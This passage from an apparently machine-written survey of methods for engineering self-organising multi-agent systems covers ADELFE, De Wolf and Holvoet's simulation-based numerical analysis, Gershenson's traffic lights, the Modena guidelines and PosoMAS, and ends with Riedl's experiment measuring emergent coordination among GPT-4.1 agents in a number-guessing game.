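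The pattern also depends on the layout. In a building with dead ends, the two corridors were only nine cells apart. Robots that see five cells ahead could not distinguish them, so they placed markers in front of both. One-way traffic did not form and deliveries fell, though the robots never jammed. Picard and Gleizes suggest changing the robots' range of vision or the strength of the markers, or adding rules that let the robots learn these values. They had set the markers' strength and rate of decay based on how long a robot takes to cross the environment. They acknowledge that ADELFE gives no guidance on such choices, so designers still have to tune the rules by trial.

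### Radio frequencies and floods

The system for assigning radio frequencies that Gleizes and Picard describe resembles the timetable more than the robots. In their small example, four agents form a ring, and the frequencies of neighbouring agents must differ by exactly the amount set for each pair: 1 for agents 1 and 2, 3 for agents 2 and 3, 2 for agents 3 and 4, and 4 for agents 4 and 1.

Suppose the current frequencies are 2, 1, 4 and 5. Agent 4 breaks both of its constraints and can satisfy both by changing to 6. Agents 1 and 3 each break one constraint, but neither can repair it without breaking its other one. Agent 4 can therefore improve the most, so it blocks its neighbours from changing at the same time and then changes to 6, which solves the problem.

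No agent sees the whole ring, so the solution counts as emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition. But the solution only has to satisfy each pair of neighbours, and the agents search for it much as a standard optimisation program would. The rule that an agent must wait after two turns in a row comes from tabu search, an optimisation technique that keeps a search from returning to solutions it has already tried.

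STAFF, the flood-forecasting program installed in the Garonne basin, is the nearest thing to an industrial application. Picard cites it as proof that adaptive multi-agent systems work on a large scale, and a program in real use is stronger evidence than a simulation with 18 classes. But STAFF is older than ADELFE, so it is evidence for the underlying theory and the skill of the specialists who applied it, not for the methodology.

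### Simulation in the design phase

In 2004, Picard proposed "living design", in which designers finish the list of non-cooperative situations while the agents are running. The designer would watch the incomplete agents, much as a biologist studies animals, and add repairs where the agents made mistakes.

*ADELFE Design, AMAS-ML in Action*, by Rougemaille, Arcangeli and colleagues, uses the code generators in ADELFE 2.0 for a simulation of foraging ants. The developer still has to write the code an ant uses to compare squares. The generators translate the rules that the designer draws, so they cannot supply a rule that the designer has overlooked.

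A later extension of ADELFE 2.0 tries to automate part of agent design. The designer gives each agent a basic behaviour, and the agent learns from its interactions during simulation how to cooperate better. The developers call this "self-design". Designers also use the simulations to build the system in stages and to find unsuitable designs early. The developers tested these agents on the Red Donkey game, a puzzle in which the player slides blocks to free the largest one.

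This addresses the problem of incomplete lists most directly, because an agent could learn a repair that nobody had thought of. But an agent can learn only from interactions it takes part in, so simulation would not help with an uneven load that no reviewer agent experiences as a failure. A puzzle is also an easy test, because its goal is fixed and clear.

### The designers' share of the credit

Picard's work on robots largely answers Fromm's 2006 doubt that ADELFE could construct "interesting new forms of emergent behavior". The robots develop one-way traffic, which is useful and is not specified in their rules, and Picard produced it deliberately. Whether it is new is less clear, because Picard first studied the problem before ADELFE existed, in order to show that traffic directions can emerge.

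ADELFE helped most with choosing the agents. Its questions led Picard from teachers and student groups to booking agents, a division a beginner might well miss. For the repairs, Picard used the seven types of non-cooperative situation and the table of an agent's states to decide where to look, but writes that finding the situations for the booking agents was not obvious and certainly not automatic.

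The robots' most productive rule, the fading markers, comes more from Picard's experience than from ADELFE. Designers using ADELFE are supposed to make agents anticipate failures, but the methodology doesn't explain how. The markers are a private version of the scent trails that ants lay, and Picard had simulated ants and groups of robots before working on ADELFE.

There is little evidence from other users. Picard mentions two projects that ADELFE's creators did not lead. One studied how yeast cells regulate their genes, and the other built a program that applies rules, with each rule as a cooperating agent. Both teams were able to follow the process, but their members were engineers, not beginners. Picard also reports that outside users understood the process but found it unclear how to make a system organise itself, and needed the most help with that. Gleizes and Picard later described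 ADELFE as a method "for engineers aware of MAS", a narrower audience than the novices it was first meant for.

None of these studies is an outside replication. The Toulouse team measured the timetable and the robots, and the engineer who wrote up the yeast project was also at an institution in Toulouse. Gleizes and Picard list 2003 work at British Telecom among the applications of their theory, which suggests that the theory had reached a company elsewhere, but that work did not repeat the timetable or robot study.

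Repeating the robot study would require only a simulation. Picard and Gleizes publish the size of the rooms, the number of robots, their range of vision and the strength of the markers. For most of the rules, however, they state which action becomes more likely in which situation, but not by how much. Another team would have to choose those numbers, and if it failed to get one-way traffic, it might not know whether the numbers or the method was at fault.

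## Methods that start from the overall behaviour

Designers who use ADELFE list what can go wrong between agents and expect a useful overall function to result. Some researchers instead start by writing down the behaviour of the whole system as a requirement, then try out local rules and use simulations to measure how close the system comes to it. The most developed method of this kind is a version of the Unified Process by Tom De Wolf and Tom Holvoet of Leuven, who had earlier worked out separate definitions of emergence and self-organisation.

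### A Unified Process for emergent behaviour

De Wolf and Holvoet argued that agent methodologies help developers design agents, rules and interactions but give no explicit support for the overall behaviour that should result. They adapted the Unified Process because industry already accepts it. Their main example is a warehouse where driverless vehicles carry loads without a central program directing them. Weyns worked on this kind of system with Egemin.

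| Activity | What the developer does | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | writes macroscopic requirements beside the usual use cases | on average, at least 60 of 100 vehicles are carrying loads |
| Design | plans how information travels between agents, then chooses a coordination mechanism | waiting loads send out a signal that empty vehicles follow |
| Implementation | programs single agents and their local rules | a vehicle moves towards the strongest signal it senses |
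| Testing and verification | analyses simulations of the whole system and takes the results into the next iteration | only 50 vehicles are carrying loads, so the rules need changing |

A macroscopic requirement remains a requirement on the whole system until the developer tests it. It does not have to be assigned to a role or agent, as a goal in MaSE or Tropos does.

In the design activity, De Wolf and Holvoet (2007) recommend starting with information flows, the routes information takes through the system. A feedback loop is a flow that comes back to affect its own source. In the warehouse, a waiting load sends out a signal, an empty vehicle follows it and takes the load, and the signal stops. De Wolf and Holvoet consider such loops a precondition for self-organisation, and they worry that engineers who begin with the details of a mechanism lose sight of the overall coordination. They draw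 the flows as UML activity diagrams. An agent's "locality" in the diagram is the part of the system whose information it can access directly. The diagrams have no way to divide a large design into reusable modules, so they become hard to follow as the system grows.

The developer then picks a mechanism from a set of patterns. Two of these are gradient fields, like the signals in the warehouse, and market-based control, in which agents buy and sell the use of resources with virtual money. For the conference, each paper's agent could pay for reviews, and each reviewer's agent could raise its price with every paper it accepted. Busy reviewers would become expensive, so papers would go to others and the load would tend to even out. The patterns give the developer a starting point, which Steels did not have, but the developer still has to decide how steeply the price should rise and what happens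 to a paper that only one expensive reviewer can judge.

### How the numerical analysis works

To check a macroscopic requirement, a developer could run the simulation for a long time and watch. De Wolf, Samaey and colleagues (2005), in *Decentralised Autonomic Computing*, thought that simple simulations did not give convincing guarantees and that formal proofs were infeasible. Their alternative uses numerical algorithms that scientists normally apply to equations. Nobody has an equation for the number of busy vehicles, so short simulations take its place. When the algorithm needs to know how the system changes from a given macroscopic state, the program does three things:

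1. It sets up many simulated warehouses that share this state but differ in their details, such as the vehicles' positions. This is called lifting.
2. It runs each of them for a short time.
3. It measures the macroscopic variable at the end and takes the average. This is called restriction.

The numerical analysis algorithm uses the result of each simulation to choose which state to try next. *Development of Self-organising Emergent Applications with Simulation-Based Numerical Analysis* (De Wolf, Holvoet and Samaey, 2006) describes this as steering and accelerating the simulation. The approach goes back to Ioannis Kevrekidis and colleagues, who call it "equation-free".

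The following warehouse figures are invented to show the arithmetic. The macroscopic variable is the number of busy vehicles out of 100, and each run lasts ten simulated minutes. The developer wants to know where this number settles.

| Busy vehicles at the start | Average after ten minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | +6 |
| 80 | 76 | −4 |
| 56 | 58 | +2 |
| 64 | 64 | 0 |

The algorithm starts with a low value and a high one. A straight line between +6 at 20 vehicles and −4 at 80 crosses zero at

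$$20 + 60 \times \frac{6}{10} = 56$$

so it tries 56 next. The number still rises there, by 2. A new line between +2 at 56 and −4 at 80 crosses zero at 64, and from 64 the average does not change.

In the table, a warehouse with 80 busy vehicles is 16 above the steady level of 64, and ten minutes later it is 12 above, so the gap shrinks by a quarter every ten minutes. A plain simulation that started from 80 would need about 100 minutes to come within one vehicle of 64. The algorithm needed four runs of ten minutes, and it would save more simulated time in a system that settles more slowly.

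The same procedure can find states that a plain simulation would never show. Suppose that 95 busy vehicles become 97 because loaded vehicles block the aisles and cannot deliver. The change is −4 at 80 busy vehicles and +2 at 95, so it crosses zero at about 90. Below 90 the warehouse returns to 64, and above 90 it jams. A plain simulation always moves away from this tipping point, so it would show some warehouses recovering and others jamming, but not where the boundary is. *Equation-Free Analysis of Macroscopic Behavior in Traffic and Pedestrian Flow* applies related techniques to traffic jams and tracks how the steady states change as a parameter varies. A warehouse developer could find out in the same way how many vehicles the building can take.

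The result is a statistical guarantee whose strength depends on the number of runs. If single runs typically end five vehicles above or below their average, 100 runs from each state give an average accurate to about one vehicle. Near the steady level, the change falls by only a quarter of a vehicle for each extra busy vehicle, so an error of one vehicle in the change becomes an error of four in the steady level. The steady level could then be anywhere from 60 to 68, which only just meets the requirement of 60. With 400 runs, the range narrows to 62 to 66.

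The guarantee also assumes that the developer has chosen the right variable. For example, 64 busy vehicles may behave differently when they are spread over the building than when they are all in one aisle. The method works if such differences disappear within about the first minute of a run. If they last, the developer needs another variable, such as how evenly the vehicles are spread. Predicting the Game of Life from the proportion of living cells fails for the same reason. Repeated runs also cannot reveal a fault in the simulation itself, such as vehicles that brake faster than real ones.

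De Wolf, Holvoet and Samaey want engineers to use the results of the analysis to shape the system step by step. The analysis shows how far the system is from the requirement, but not which rule to change. If only 50 vehicles are busy, the signal may be too weak, or several vehicles may be heading for the same load. Engineers have to think of these explanations before they can use the analysis to test them.

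### Gershenson's five steps

Fromm expected that a general method for engineering self-organising systems, if there was one, would contain five steps Carlos Gershenson had proposed: representation, modelling, simulation, application and evaluation. Gershenson's *Design and Control of Self-organizing Systems* (2007) describes any system as a set of agents with goals and calls the degree to which goals are met "satisfaction". Its main premise is that reducing "friction" between agents makes the whole system perform better.

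Traffic lights, one of Gershenson's applications, show how the steps work:

1. Representation: the developer describes the cars and lights as agents and chooses a measure for the whole, such as average waiting time.
2. Modelling: the developer looks for a mechanism that reduces friction. Here, friction means cars holding one another up.
3. Simulation: the developer tests the mechanism on simulated streets and revises it.
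4. Application: engineers try it on real lights.
5. Evaluation: they compare the result with the old system.

In Gershenson's mechanism, each junction adds up the time that cars spend approaching or waiting at its red light, and switches when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 40 car-seconds, two cars trigger the switch after 20 seconds and eight cars after five. Small groups therefore wait until others join them, while large groups get a green light quickly, sometimes before they have to stop. Neighbouring lights come to coordinate without exchanging messages.

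Developers can look for friction much as they look for non-cooperative situations in ADELFE, though ADELFE is more specific because it lists seven types of failure to check. Gershenson's method has the advantage of also requiring developers to measure the whole system, which reveals repairs that only move a problem elsewhere. For example, nothing improves if a reviewer passes a dull paper to a colleague who is just as bored by it. The solution to the traffic example depends mainly on the idea of adding up waiting time, but the five steps would not lead every developer to that idea. It belongs to step 2, where the only guidance is to look for friction.

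### The Modena guidelines

After extending Gaia, Franco Zambonelli turned to systems that organise themselves. In *Methodological Guidelines for Engineering Self-organization and Emergence*, Noël and Zambonelli (2015) concentrate on deciding what should be an agent. Designers of self-organising systems cannot divide up the overall behaviour in advance, but they can choose the agents and what each can do alone. This choice limits the overall behaviours that can arise.

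Noël and Zambonelli recommend making each element of the problem an agent with that element's real abilities. The agents base their decisions only on things that exist in the problem. In their example, robots search an unknown building for victims, and securing each victim takes several robots. The robots can communicate only over a limited range, so nobody can specify for each robot what "search efficiently" means for the group. No robot has a search plan for the building. A robot that sees a victim or an unexplored area announces it, and others pass the news on. A robot with nothing to do nearby uses this news to go where it seems to be needed.

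For the conference, the guideline would produce agents for papers and reviewers. It would rule out the Allocator in the Prometheus design, because an allocator is part of a solution. This would correct Prometheus's bias towards putting functionalities that share data into one agent.

The guideline does not settle every case, though. Both sets of agents that Picard tried in the timetabling program correspond to elements of the problem, which includes teachers and student groups as well as classes that need a place. Copying the problem would therefore have allowed both the first design, which Picard had to abandon, and the second. It would probably not have suggested the division by hours ahead in the flood-forecasting program STAFF.

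Noël and Zambonelli present the strategy as a complement to existing methods and do not address how an agent should choose its best action. They implemented the robot example but also used it to develop the guideline, so it is not an independent test.

### PosoMAS

PosoMAS is a process from the University of Augsburg for open self-organising systems, in which agents may be selfish, erratic or malicious. Steghöfer, Seebach and colleagues (2014), in *PosoMAS*, built it on OpenUP, an open version of the Unified Process. It consists of "practices", which are packages of tasks and guidance that a team can combine with an agile process or with a waterfall. Five of them cover most of the design:

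- Goal-driven requirements elicitation breaks the system's goals down into requirements. The team also lists sources of uncertainty and ways of dealing with them.
- Pattern-driven design collects published patterns for agents, interactions and whole systems.
- Evolutionary agent design lets the team refine each type of agent as the requirements become clearer.
- Agent system design covers the surroundings, such as hardware, outside users and interfaces.
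- Agent organisation design covers lasting structures, such as hierarchies, and temporary ones, such as coalitions.

For the conference, the team could start from the goal that the number of papers per reviewer differs by at most one. Since reviewers may drop out, the team could allow a difference of two in the last week. This is better than a fixed requirement, which the system would break as soon as someone fell ill.

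Steghöfer and colleagues write that self-organisation usually comes from low-level interactions, which developers then have to reconcile with top-down requirements. The practices help with both the interactions and the requirements, and the patterns suggest mechanisms, but the team has to reconcile the two itself. In 2014 the practices did not yet include testing or deployment, so a team that followed them would have a clear macroscopic goal but no prescribed way to check whether the system met it.

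They evaluated PosoMAS in two case studies and a qualitative comparison with other processes, and drew lessons from simulated development efforts. These exercises have the same limits as the case studies of other methodologies. In the comparison, PosoMAS was the only process rated "full" on all four requirements: extensibility, independence from particular tools and agent designs, separation of different parts of the architecture, and attention to interactions and organisations. This result is unsurprising because the Augsburg team had written the requirements for PosoMAS. The team recommends other processes to those with other needs. According to the project's website, *Process for open self-organising Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), the current release dates from April 2015.

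### What is left to the designer

| Method | Wanted overall behaviour | Where local rules come from | Check on the whole system | What the designer still has to invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Wolf and Holvoet | a requirement with measurable variables | information flows and coordination patterns | numerical analysis of simulations | the variables, and the change to make after a bad result |
| Gershenson | satisfaction of the whole system | a search for friction | simulation, then comparison with the old system | the mechanism that reduces friction |
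| Noël and Zambonelli | requirements, some of which nobody can fully specify | the elements of the problem | none prescribed | how agents choose their actions |
| PosoMAS | goals, with allowances for uncertainty | published patterns | not covered in 2014 | how to combine the patterns |

Most of this could be added to the six methodologies. The numerical analysis needs only a simulation and a variable to measure, so a team could apply it to reviewer agents it had designed with Prometheus, much as Ahmadi Pargo and colleagues added their own statistics to the irrigation system. It would be particularly useful with ADELFE, because a designer who had listed failures of cooperation could measure whether the repairs spread the load evenly, which the agents cannot detect.

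All four methods still rely on the designer to invent the local rules. They differ from trial and error mainly in what happens after the designer proposes them. With De Wolf and Holvoet's analysis, for example, the designer can quickly find out whether the rules fail and by how much.

### Measuring coordination among language-model agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language-model agents coordinate without communicating and whether prompts change how they do it.

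Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, play a guessing game. In each round every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know how many are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents usually fail. Suppose ten agents need their guesses to add up to 137, and each agent halves the remaining range every round. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140, and are then stuck between 13 and 14. To win, seven agents have to guess 14 while three guess 13, so they have to behave differently even though they all get the same feedback.

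Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. All the agents received the rules and advice to halve the range. In the "persona" condition, each agent also had a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had a persona and an instruction to think about what others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them. (No group had the instruction without personas, so its separate effect is unknown.)

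One of Riedl's measures asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own next state better than its members do separately:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Suppose two agents each call heads or tails at random, but whether their calls match stays the same from round to round. Either call alone reveals nothing about whether the next calls match, but whether the current calls match reveals it completely, so $S = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. If both agents always make the same call as each other and repeat it every round, each alone reveals everything, and $S = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. A positive score is a sign of emergence, but a negative one does not rule it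 out, because agents that duplicate one another lower the score.

Short, noisy games can produce positive scores by chance. Riedl therefore shuffled the order of the rounds many times, recalculated the score each time, and subtracted the typical shuffled score from the original. Riedl also applied measures to pairs of agents. To test whether the coordination was related to the goal, Riedl measured how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error.

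| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ above its shuffled value | yes | yes | yes, but weakly ($p = 0.02$) |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error | no | no | yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | fewest | more | most |
| Success rate | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

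Personas made the agents behave more differently from one another, and the instruction to think about others tied their behaviour to the group's goal. Neither changed how often the groups won. Riedl found some sign that the instruction helped indirectly by increasing synergy, but the effect just missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.053$). Groups did better when they had both synergy and duplication, so agents apparently need to work toward the same goal as well as differ from one another.

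The evidence for emergence is weaker than the table suggests. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant $S$ when tested one at a time, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling all the groups. The measure of synergy between pairs also depends on the method. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, only the plain and persona groups passed one test, and only the third condition passed a stricter one.

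In further experiments, three of four other models succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly swung between too high and too low. Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck deliberating about what the others would do. These results come from one game and from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may coordinate differently.

The unchanged success rate matters most when specifying such a system. The groups would have met a requirement like "the agents show synergy" in all three conditions without getting any better at the game. The specification should state the outcome, such as hitting the target within a set number of rounds, and the developer can use measures like Riedl's to investigate why a group fails.

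The prompt then serves as the local rule. Its instruction to complement others mentions roles, which gives the agents a general idea of the pattern the designer wants. But they have no record of which agents guess 13 and which guess 14, so that division can still count as emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition. A designer can test several wordings in randomised trials, as Riedl did, but still has to think of them.

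The specification would also have to fix the test conditions. In Riedl's preliminary tests, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of ten had little more than half the odds of a group of three. Making the model's answers more random raised the odds. For the conference, the requirement might be that every paper has three reviews by the deadline in at least 95% of 200 simulated runs, with 110 agents, a named model and a fixed prompt. If the organisers switched to a newer model the following year, they would have to repeat the runs, even if the prompt stayed the same.
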